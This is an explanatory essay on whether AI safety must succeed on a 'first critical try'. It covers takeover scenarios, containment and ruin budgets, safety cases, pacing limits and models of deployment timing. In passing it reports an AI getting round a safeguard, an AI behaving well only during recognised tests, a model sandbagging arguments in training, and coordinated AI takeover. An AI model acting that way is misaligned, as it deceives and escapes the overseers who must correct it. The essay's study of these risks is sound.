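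At some point, an AI system may be able to kill or permanently disempower everyone if it tries. Using such a system is a critical try, a central idea in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky accepted that people can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems whose failures they would survive, but argued that they have to get the first critical try right. Yudkowsky was very pessimistic about how well lessons from the weaker systems would apply to one that powerful.

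Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky often blurred the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejected the second claim and expected ordinary research and development to teach people a lot. Sam Marks, another researcher, objected that talk of a first critical try played down the value of non-critical trials. For example, AI systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise.

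OpenAI's long-running model later wrote openly that it was getting round a safeguard. This shows that some misbehaviour appears early and in plain sight, but not that fixing it prevents more competent misbehaviour.

Yudkowsky's May 2026 *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* discusses the losses of the Viking 1 lander and Mars Observer, a spacecraft that NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned from earlier probes, tested on the ground and understood the physics extremely well, but it couldn't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth. In Yudkowsky's account, the mission nearly worked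 because of that earlier learning.

The essay's third example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929 using the lessons of the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 Germany got through in time to defeat them. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing after another. But France couldn't study the first battalions and rebuild its defences before the next ones arrived, and once defeated, it had no second chance to apply what it had learned.

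Yudkowsky argues that the change from weak AI to superintelligence will be much larger than the change from NASA's test chambers to space, and that AI researchers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft. Some difference in conditions is also unavoidable, because every safe experiment uses an AI that couldn't take over, and a clever enough AI would know that. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because a thief has good reason to return the ten.

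The examples show that careful people can learn a lot and still fail, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose cases that ended badly. One reader pointed out that Germany also had only one try in 1940 and won. Viking 1 itself had landed safely on Mars on the first American attempt.

### Learning something and learning enough

The discussion under *Irretrievability* narrowed the disagreement. One commenter argued that the question had always been whether people learn enough from weaker systems, not whether they learn anything. If someone asks whether this month's painting sales will cover the rent, saying that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer the question. Another commenter accepted this but noted that the dispute then becomes about how much of that learning will transfer, and the essay gives no way to measure it.

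Marks then restated the earlier objection in similar terms. Each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so there will be critical tries. That probability depends heavily on what people do beforehand with less capable AI, including alignment research, strengthening the world's defences and getting useful work out of the weaker systems. How much this helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the systems are to the next ones. This is close to the generation model, with transfer as one factor setting each new p_i.

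Marks expects a finite number of these rounds, ending either in catastrophe or in AI systems that can safely handle the rest themselves. Another commenter was less sure that the rounds would end that way. If AI systems keep designing better ones, most new generations will appear after people have stopped contributing much, and each generation will have to pass on its good intentions to the next.

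Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, also expects several critical tries. Kokotajlo thinks a try can be more or less of a "first", depending on how much it differs from everything before it. The first launch into orbit is very much a first try, but sending new astronauts up in a capsule that has already flown ten times hardly is. If the only difficulties were a single critical try and people's usual optimism about their own projects, Kokotajlo would put the chance of failure at about a third. Two such tries, if they were independent, would raise it to 56%. Adding in secrecy, poor understanding of AI and pressure from competitors, Kokotajlo gives an 80% or 90% chance of failure if companies race ahead on their current plans. These estimates are personal judgements made without a formal method.

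By contrast, a reader who studies forecasting argued that we can learn something about almost any event from similar cases, so anyone who predicts that one future step will differ from all the earlier ones should give specific reasons. Grace's history of technology supports this starting point. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo do give a specific reason, which is that an AI may behave differently once it knows that it could succeed.

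### Four ways AI systems could be able to take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that critical tries are common and usually harmless, and are frightening only when failure is reasonably likely. For example, sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water might contain a deadly poison, but that is too unlikely to worry about.

Carlsmith then describes four situations in which AI systems could disempower humanity. The situations differ in how many systems have to seek power and whether those systems have to work together.

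| Who could take over | What would have to happen | How hard the situation is to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI system alone | That system tries | Possible to avoid, and worth aiming for |
| A group that can coordinate | They all join the attempt | Harder |
| A group acting separately within a short period | They all seek power at about the same time | Harder still |
| A group acting separately over a long period | They seek power at different times, and people fail to correct enough of the cases | Easier than over a short period |

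People could avoid the first situation by keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI system. This would be difficult if one system could improve or copy itself very quickly, which is one reason acceleration matters so much. It is easier if many organisations have powerful AI and defences keep improving.

But the rest of the world will probably get part of its strength from other AI systems. A company may need one powerful AI to protect its network from another, or to check work that no person can follow. If all these systems worked together, they might succeed where each would fail alone. Developers can make this less likely by relying on ordinary software and human labour where possible, and by cutting off the channels AI systems could use to plan together. Carlsmith expects both to become harder as the systems become much more capable than people.

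Cutting those channels doesn't help if the systems can take over without a plan. A war or natural disaster might give many of them the same opportunity at once, or one system's open attempt might prompt others to follow. If the attempts are spread over a longer period, people have more chance to deal with one escaped system before the next acts. But many small losses of control could still build up faster than people can reverse them.

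People can remove one kind of critical try by avoiding situations where a group of AI systems is strong enough to take over. If they can't avoid such a situation, their safety depends on whether the systems choose to take over. They also may not know when they have entered one, since nothing visible has to change when the systems become strong enough.

### Getting it right the first time

Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example of a technical success at the first attempt. People achieve such successes by practising in less dangerous conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 km of the Moon's surface and came home. When Apollo 11 landed two months later, only the last part of the journey was untried.

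Carlsmith thinks the real worry with AI is whether similar practice is possible, which he treats as separate from whether there will be a critical try. A lunar lander works the same way whether or not anyone is rehearsing, but an advanced AI might recognise a rehearsal and behave well only until it ends. Kokotajlo points out that even an honest AI might change its mind later, when many copies have worked together for months and met ideas that never came up in testing. Developers could make the rehearsals more realistic, or look inside the model for signs that it is treating them as tests. Whether that would be enough depends on how well those methods carry over to a system nobody has used before.

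## What can make trials survivable?

Even when people can't rehearse the real thing, they can often limit the harm a failed trial would do. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, studied how American regulators had tried to do this for toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering research, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They found several sensible strategies where they had expected mismanagement, though nobody had applied all of the strategies fully.

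In their account, trial and error works well when errors do bearable harm and clear feedback arrives soon. Where either condition is missing, planners often try to replace trials with analysis, which takes knowledge they don't have. Morone and Woodhouse recommend changing the conditions so that trials become usable again. If feedback is slow, for example, people can try several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did for enriching uranium. If errors could be catastrophic, regulators should:

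1. Take precautions before the first trial. They can ban the most dangerous uses, limit the scale, contain accidents, or require backups that stop an error from becoming an accident.
2. Err on the side of caution, by planning for the worst credible case and making whoever wants to go ahead show that it is safe.
3. Test for the worst risks first, under controlled conditions.
4. Learn from experience, with a system for reporting and correcting errors already in place.
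5. Tighten or relax the precautions as evidence comes in.

### What the cases showed

Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to this ideal. In the mid-1970s, scientists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and start an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) at first banned six classes of experiment, including any that deliberately released altered organisms. It graded the rest by potential hazard and allowed the most hazardous only in laboratories with air locks and decontamination systems, and only with bacteria too weak to survive outside.

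Researchers then tested the fears. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the standard laboratory bacteria, which all died within days. In a worst-case experiment, researchers gave mice bacteria carrying a virus's DNA. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and that one did so far less often than the virus itself. Critics pointed out that this was a new route to disease. The NIH relaxed its rules four times between 1978 and 1982 as the evidence accumulated.

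Morone and Woodhouse accept that this was the easiest of their cases, because scientists could contain the hazard and test it on a small scale. Nuclear engineers had a harder problem. They had relied on a containment building to contain whatever escaped from a reactor, but from the mid-1960s reactors were too large for anyone to guarantee that the building would hold. They then had to prevent meltdowns, which meant anticipating every way one could start.

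Layers of protection still mattered a great deal. The 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, followed about as many errors as the Three Mile Island accident. But at Bhopal the cooling unit was off, the equipment for burning escaped gas was out for repair, and the spare tank was full. At least 2,000 people died, whereas Three Mile Island caused no serious health effects.

The five cases can't show how often these strategies fail, since Morone and Woodhouse set out to explain why the United States had avoided catastrophe. They accepted that luck played a part and that some harm might not have appeared yet. They also thought ozone damage might be somewhat less than first expected, although in 1985 British scientists had reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

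### Where the first error may be the last

Some organisations have to perform well without the chance to learn from a major accident. *Organizing for Reliability* describes how researchers became interested in groups "in which the first error was the last trial". *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on field research in three such organisations: the US air traffic control system, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and a Californian power company whose grid included a nuclear plant. All three were far more reliable than organisational theories predicted for such hazardous and complex work.

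These organisations stood out partly because authority worked differently in normal operations, busy periods and emergencies. Some also moved trial and error into simulators, where pilots and air traffic controllers practise emergencies and can fail repeatedly without hurting anyone.

Todd La Porte argued that regulators of many risky technologies must try to avoid all errors. Morone and Woodhouse replied that this is realistic only when people have nearly complete information and there are few ways to go wrong, as in air traffic control. A developer with a new kind of AI model has neither advantage. The researchers who studied these organisations also chose them because they were doing unusually well, so the studies don't show how many others used the same practices and still had a disaster. An AI company can copy the drills and clear lines of authority, but it should also assume that it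 will make mistakes.

### A ruin budget

A developer can decide in advance how much risk of ruin to accept over a whole series of releases. For example, a limit of 1% over 50 releases allows a risk of about 0.02% for each. Confirming a risk that low from the track record alone would take about 15,000 releases without ruin.

American nuclear regulators had the same difficulty. In 1982 they proposed that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so for a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, the goal allowed about one fatal accident every 10,000 years. By the rule of three, 100 such reactors would have to run for about 300 years without a fatal accident to confirm that they met the goal.

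The alternative was to break an accident into a chain of smaller events and estimate the probability of each. Engineers had very little data on meltdowns, but plenty on how often pumps and pipes failed.

A developer can do something similar. Suppose it cautiously assumes that every new system will try to do something ruinous. Let b be the chance that such an attempt gets past the system's containment, and c the chance that nobody can then stop it in time. The risk per release is b × c, which meets the budget if b is at most 1% and c is at most 2%. Showing this takes about 300 clean tests of containment and 150 clean recovery drills, so 450 tests can do the work of 15,000 releases. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so the chance that both hold could be as low as 90%.)

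The tests have to be harmless but as demanding as real deployment. Developers could ask experts or a less dangerous model to attack the containment, but both may miss methods that a more capable system would use. The calculation can also fail if a single flaw defeats both layers. If one release in 1,000 has such a flaw, the risk is at least 0.1%, five times the budget, and 450 tests would probably miss it.

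Developers can sometimes avoid estimating such small probabilities by changing the design. Morone and Woodhouse describe proposals for reactors that would shut themselves down even if their controls and cooling failed. Similarly, a developer doesn't have to estimate how often a model would misuse a payment system if the model has no way to make payments. Limiting a model's capabilities or access works this way, as long as the model can't get around the limit.

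The releases don't all need the same share of the risk budget. If 49 minor updates each carry a 0.005% risk, about 0.75% remains for one large change. But when all of humanity would bear the loss, every developer draws on the same budget. Five developers with 50 releases each would have an average of only 0.004% per release. We can't calculate whether 1% is acceptable. The nuclear regulators' numerical goal did not end the arguments over safety, partly because nobody could tell whether a reactor had met it.

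### What staged release can limit

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users, fixes the problems they find, and then lets more people in. Suppose a fault will harm one user in 10,000, and the developer plans stages of 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million users. The first stage has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. The second will almost certainly reveal it, after about ten people are harmed. Fixing the fault before the third stage would prevent about 1,000 more cases.

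If a single case would be ruinous, the second stage is still almost certain to reveal the fault, but only by causing the ruin. Staged release works well against harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but does little against a harm that one copy of a model can cause, unless earlier stages produce a warning or a near miss.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use a distinction from Paul Christiano that makes this more precise. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions a system makes before its developer can retrain it. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, continual retraining could then keep the total loss over T decisions to roughly

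ρk√T

so the average loss per decision would shrink towards zero.

If the worst decision costs $1,000 (ρ) and the system makes 500 decisions between rounds of training (k), ρk is $500,000. Starting with fewer users reduces k, because the system makes fewer decisions before a fix, but it doesn't reduce ρ. To reduce ρ, the developer has to limit what each copy can do, for example by removing permissions or network access. If ρ is the loss of everything, the guarantee is useless however small the first stage is.

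### What safety frameworks and safety cases require

AI companies have adopted safety frameworks meant to identify dangerous systems before release. A framework lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and specifies the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Models with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes, also needed safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework called for a review before the external launch of any model that reached a "critical capability level", and before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's 2024 policy tied capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels, each with stricter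 security and deployment rules than the last.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. It might argue that the system can't cause a catastrophe, that the developer's controls would stop it from causing one, or that it wouldn't try to. According to Buhl and colleagues, by May 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future models that crossed its thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents.

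Buhl and colleagues sketch a case of the third kind for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They would train the model through debates in which one copy argues for an answer, another looks for flaws, and people judge the result. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the model good at the debate game.
2. A model that is good at the game is mostly honest.
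3. Further training during use keeps it that way.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Much of the safety comes from the setting in which the model works. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another can run experiments, but only in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the whole data centre. This limits the damage any run can do and makes it harder for one run to build on another.

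Each claim has gaps. A model might avoid using its best arguments in training so that people never learn to reward them, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. They conclude that nobody can currently make a strong safety argument from the sketch. The sketch also covers only low-stakes settings and systems slightly better than people.

A safety argument that was sound in one setting can fail in another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. But it worked differently in the airliner, and pilots weren't aware of this, which led to fatal crashes. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole system, including the company's incentives and communication, so good test results for a model aren't enough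 to establish it. They are sceptical of research on hypothetical AI catastrophes, but their point applies equally to those.

Somebody outside the company also needs to be able to check the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, such as internal tests of research ability. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, but most readers have to trust METR and Anthropic.

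### How large is the next step?

A developer that wants to learn from each system about the next also has to keep the steps between them small. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on AI development and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training.

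Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it doesn't measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second phase of training. Second, companies can change the figure by adjusting how they train or measure. Third, a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The figures from Kaplan's paper, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), illustrate the first drawback. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

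| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but the 22-point difference between them equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. A loss limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

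Anthropic warned that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train models, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The first model after the pause might then be a larger jump than the limit was meant to allow.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has a similar weakness. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, and many used far less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that these operation counts include reinforcement learning and worries that such low counts undermine proposed international agreements, which would monitor only large computing clusters. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may have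 used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

As training methods improve, a developer can make a much more capable model with the same compute, so a fixed compute limit allows larger and larger jumps in capability over time. Regulators can still use compute to find the companies worth watching, but it is a poor guide to how different the next model will be.

Kaplan wants companies to combine several measures, including AI's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to internal data.

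In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research. In their example, that research's share of compute falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Companies would log every job their chips run. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could cheat on the basic scheme, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Their approach limits how much effort goes into the next step, though a lucky discovery could still make that step large.

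### Models that never leave the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in late November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, so the report doesn't show how widespread each view was.

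The size of the next step in capability adds to the worry. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's paper, notes that the paper's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored significantly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security.

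Anthropic is right that internal use is still a trial. The trial begins when the model first acts, which may be during training. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, and the company can still switch it off. But inside the company, the model may write code for the monitoring systems or help train its successor, so a failure could damage the tools needed to fix it. Internal use also leaves fewer people to notice what goes wrong. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the topics of the August report.

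A ruin budget should therefore cover training and internal use as well as release. If three quarters of a model's risk comes before release, cancelling the release removes only the last quarter. Mills describes a middle course in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves but offer outsiders narrower products based on them, such as products for science or business. This would reduce misuse and still provide some feedback from real users. Companies would also need to make the internal trial safer by restricting, before the model starts work, what it can do on their systems.

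## Can waiting be more dangerous than trying?

Holding a model back can also cause harm. If the model would have helped doctors catch cancers early, some patients who could have been saved will die. A less careful company may also release a worse model in the meantime.

### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

Days after the accident at Three Mile Island, political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Trial Without Error* (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error. He argued that people who must know how an action will turn out before they take it can't do anything new. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because it means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another, and the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Early models of a technology are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people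 learn from the failures.

Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* developed this into a theory with two strategies. Anticipation means trying to prevent harm, and resilience means learning and recovering from it. Resilience takes money, knowledge and other resources that are useful against dangers nobody foresaw. Money spent on preventing an imagined danger isn't available for a real one. *Risk and Safety*, which Wildavsky wrote with his son Adam, cites an estimate that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace.

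Forbidding a risk in one place can also move it to another. A country that closes its nuclear plants and burns more coal avoids reactor accidents but has dirtier air. If a hospital rejects an AI diagnostic tool because the tool makes mistakes, patients are still exposed to the mistakes its doctors already make.

Wildavsky argued that society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, thought this went too far, because some of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. Short also objected that the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who benefit from the trial.

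### How far the argument reaches

Wildavsky allowed for exceptions. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a world so fragile that the slightest error could cause a catastrophe. People there would have to anticipate the difficulties they couldn't recover from. But people can imagine a potentially limitless number of disasters, and preparing for all of them could use up everything they have. As a compromise, the 1979 letter proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they occur.

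The book sets a stricter test for choosing anticipation. According to Short, Wildavsky preferred it only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. This test is sensible for survivable harms, because a badly aimed precaution may do more damage than the danger itself. But it is a poor test for a ruinous harm that nobody understands well, because people can't recover from such a harm, even though their ignorance makes it harder to prevent.

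Wildavsky also argued, in his "rule of sacrifice", that the whole stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. This holds when a single company goes bankrupt, but not when a failure destroys the whole or all the parts fail together. Short raised a similar worry that accumulated damage may be pushing the biosphere toward a threshold beyond which it cannot recover.

So Wildavsky's argument applies to most uses of AI but not to the ones that could end in ruin, where people have to compare the risks of acting with the risks of waiting.

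### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why an irreversible decision deserves extra caution. Someone who waits can still choose either way later, perhaps with better information. The value of keeping that choice is called option value.

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it produces a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it causes a harm of 30 in each period it runs. The expected value of deploying it for one period is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

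If deployment is reversible, the developer can deploy now and withdraw the system after one period if it proves harmful. The first period is worth 2 and the second is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, for a total of 10. If deployment is irreversible, a harmful system runs in both periods, so the total is 2 + 2 = 4.

The value of waiting depends on how people learn whether a system is safe. If research during the first period reveals this, the developer deploys only a safe system in the second, which is worth 8. If only use reveals it, the developer knows no more by the second period than before, and deploying then is worth 2.

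| Cost of harm per period | Can the developer withdraw the system? | Deploy now | Wait, if waiting reveals the truth | Wait, if only use reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Yes | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 30 | No | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 300 | Yes | −44 | 8 | 0 |
| 300 | No | −104 | 8 | 0 |

When the cost is 30 and the developer cannot withdraw the system, deploying is worth 4. Waiting is worth only 2 if the developer ignores the chance to learn, so they would deploy. Learning adds 6 to the value of waiting, bringing it to 8, so waiting is the better choice.

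If the harm is a loss of 300, deploying for one period is worth −52 on average. Learning whether the system is safe is worth at most 8, which is far too little to make up for that loss, even if the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. If only use can reveal whether the system is safe, the best choice is never to deploy it, even though it is probably safe. Wildavsky was right that such caution sacrifices benefits, but here the expected harm outweighs them.

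A smaller trial might solve the problem. If a trial at 1% of full scale always showed whether the system was harmful, the expected loss from the trial would be about 0.5, and the whole plan would be worth about 7.5. But like any small first stage of a release, the trial might miss the harm, or cause all of it if one copy is enough to do so.

### Why economists disagree about the pace

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman favour gradual adoption. Their paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy in which many sectors can adopt a more productive technology that might turn out to be harmful. Society learns about the danger as time passes, however little it uses the technology, and may be unable to reverse adoption. The best path typically starts slowly and then speeds up. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, the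 faster the technology improves, the slower adoption should be, because the growth that raises the benefits also raises the damage a mistake would do.

Joshua Gans (2024) reached a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by changing the assumption about learning. In the paper's two-period model, people discover harm only by using AI. A planner chooses how widely to adopt it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). If AI is harmful, the chance that the first period reveals this equals the level of adoption.

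Let b be the benefit of full adoption in one period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and μ the chance that it is. If the planner can reverse adoption and values both periods equally, full adoption is worthwhile when

(b − μd) + (1 − μ)b > 0

The value of adopting AI is the expected result of the first period plus the benefit of continuing if AI proves safe. Suppose, as in the example, that AI brings a benefit of 10 and a harmful system also does 40 in damage, for a net loss of 30. The planner should then adopt AI fully if the chance of harm is below 40%. If nobody could learn anything from adoption, the limit would be 25%, so learning by doing favours faster adoption.

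If adoption is irreversible, the planner in Gans's model may do best by adopting partially at first. With a 20% chance of harm, adopting at two thirds of full scale in the first period is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for full adoption and 2 for waiting. With a 27% chance of harm, adoption loses money on average in any one period, but the planner should still start at about 45% of full scale because of what it might learn in the first period. If the harm costs 300, the planner shouldn't adopt at all at either probability.

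The two models lead to different advice mainly because they make different factual assumptions about whether testing can reveal the harm. Gans points out that testing before release works well for medicines and building codes, but is worse at showing how people will change their behaviour in response to a product. Limited use of OpenAI's long-running model also revealed failures that tests had missed. But Gans was mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, which society can respond to after they appear.

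### When is another year worth it?

A developer whose system could cause ruin at launch can compare launching now with launching in a year. Let P be the chance that launching now causes ruin, and P′ the chance that launching after another year of safety work does. Let s be the chance that something else, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, causes ruin during that year. Let ℓ be the share of the launch's total benefit that would be lost by waiting a year.

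If a successful launch is worth 1 and ruin is worth 0, launching now is worth 1 − P. Waiting a year is worth (1 − s)(1 − ℓ)(1 − P′). When s and ℓ are small, waiting is better if approximately

P − P′ > (s + ℓ)(1 − P′)

When the launch risk is small, the last factor is close to 1. The rule is then to wait as long as another year would lower the launch risk by more than that year's ruin risk and lost benefit combined.

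Suppose the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year, the yearly risk of ruin from other causes is 0.1%, and each year of delay loses 0.5% of the benefit. The developer should then wait six years, by which time the launch risk is 2.6%. If delay lost almost none of the benefit, the developer should wait 14 years, and the launch risk would fall to 0.44%. But if the yearly risk of ruin from other causes were 1%, and each year of delay still lost 0.5% of the benefit, the developer should wait only two years and launch at a risk of 6.4%.

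Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also weighs background risk against launch risk and concludes that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

The rule accounts for only the next year, so following it can mean launching too early if a breakthrough in safety is several years away. It also doesn't test whether launching is better than never launching. A developer must check that separately, because once safety work stops helping, the rule always favours launching now over launching later, even at a 90% risk.

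### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries the same chance of extinction every year it runs, and a planner chooses when to stop it. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer, according to Bostrom's summary of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

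A simple version shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of life once AI stops. Running AI a little longer is worthwhile while

0.10 × c u′(c) > 0.01 × u(c)

where c is consumption, u(c) is the utility of a year of life and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption.

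With logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. The planner then runs AI for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times richer and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If utility instead has an upper limit (7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and starts at 1), the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a 4.4% chance of extinction. The two cases differ only in how much utility people get from being very rich, since the danger and the growth rate are the same in both.

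If AI also lowers ordinary death rates, Jones's planner accepts a much higher total risk of extinction. The benefit is then extra years of life, which may lose value more slowly than extra income does.

### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that existential risks leave no opportunity to learn from errors. In a 2026 paper, he develops an argument about death rates. The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. It counts only the interests of people who already exist.

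Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if the chance x of killing everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%. This is where life expectancy breaks even, and Bostrom does not present it as an acceptable risk. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

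Safety work can make waiting worthwhile. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the launch risk P falls at a continuous rate r, Bostrom's model favours waiting while

rP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

The left-hand side is the yearly fall in launch risk. The right-hand side is mostly the chance of dying during the year and missing a successful launch. The table shows the results for a launch risk that starts at 50%.

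| Fall in launch risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 9.8% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 2% | None | 50% |

Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress makes waiting pointless, because people die faster than the launch becomes safer.

These results depend heavily on what people value. If people care 3% less about each successive year of the future, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97% to 44%. The best delay in the last row of the table rises from zero to about 22 years, with a 32% risk at launch. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the 44% limit would rise to 72%. Giving priority to people who are badly off usually favours an earlier launch, since the old and sick can't wait long, while believing that life adds little value after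 about 70 favours a later one.

Counting future generations could change the answer far more. A year's delay deprives many people alive today of their only chance of a much longer life, but it may make almost no difference to a civilisation that could last millions of years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, when future generations count, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

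Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the actual system and use it to help with the research. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This plan works only if developers can study the system safely.

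In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* post expected people to quote the paper that way despite its caveats. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people's interests was not an all-things-considered view, but might be part of a more plausible one.

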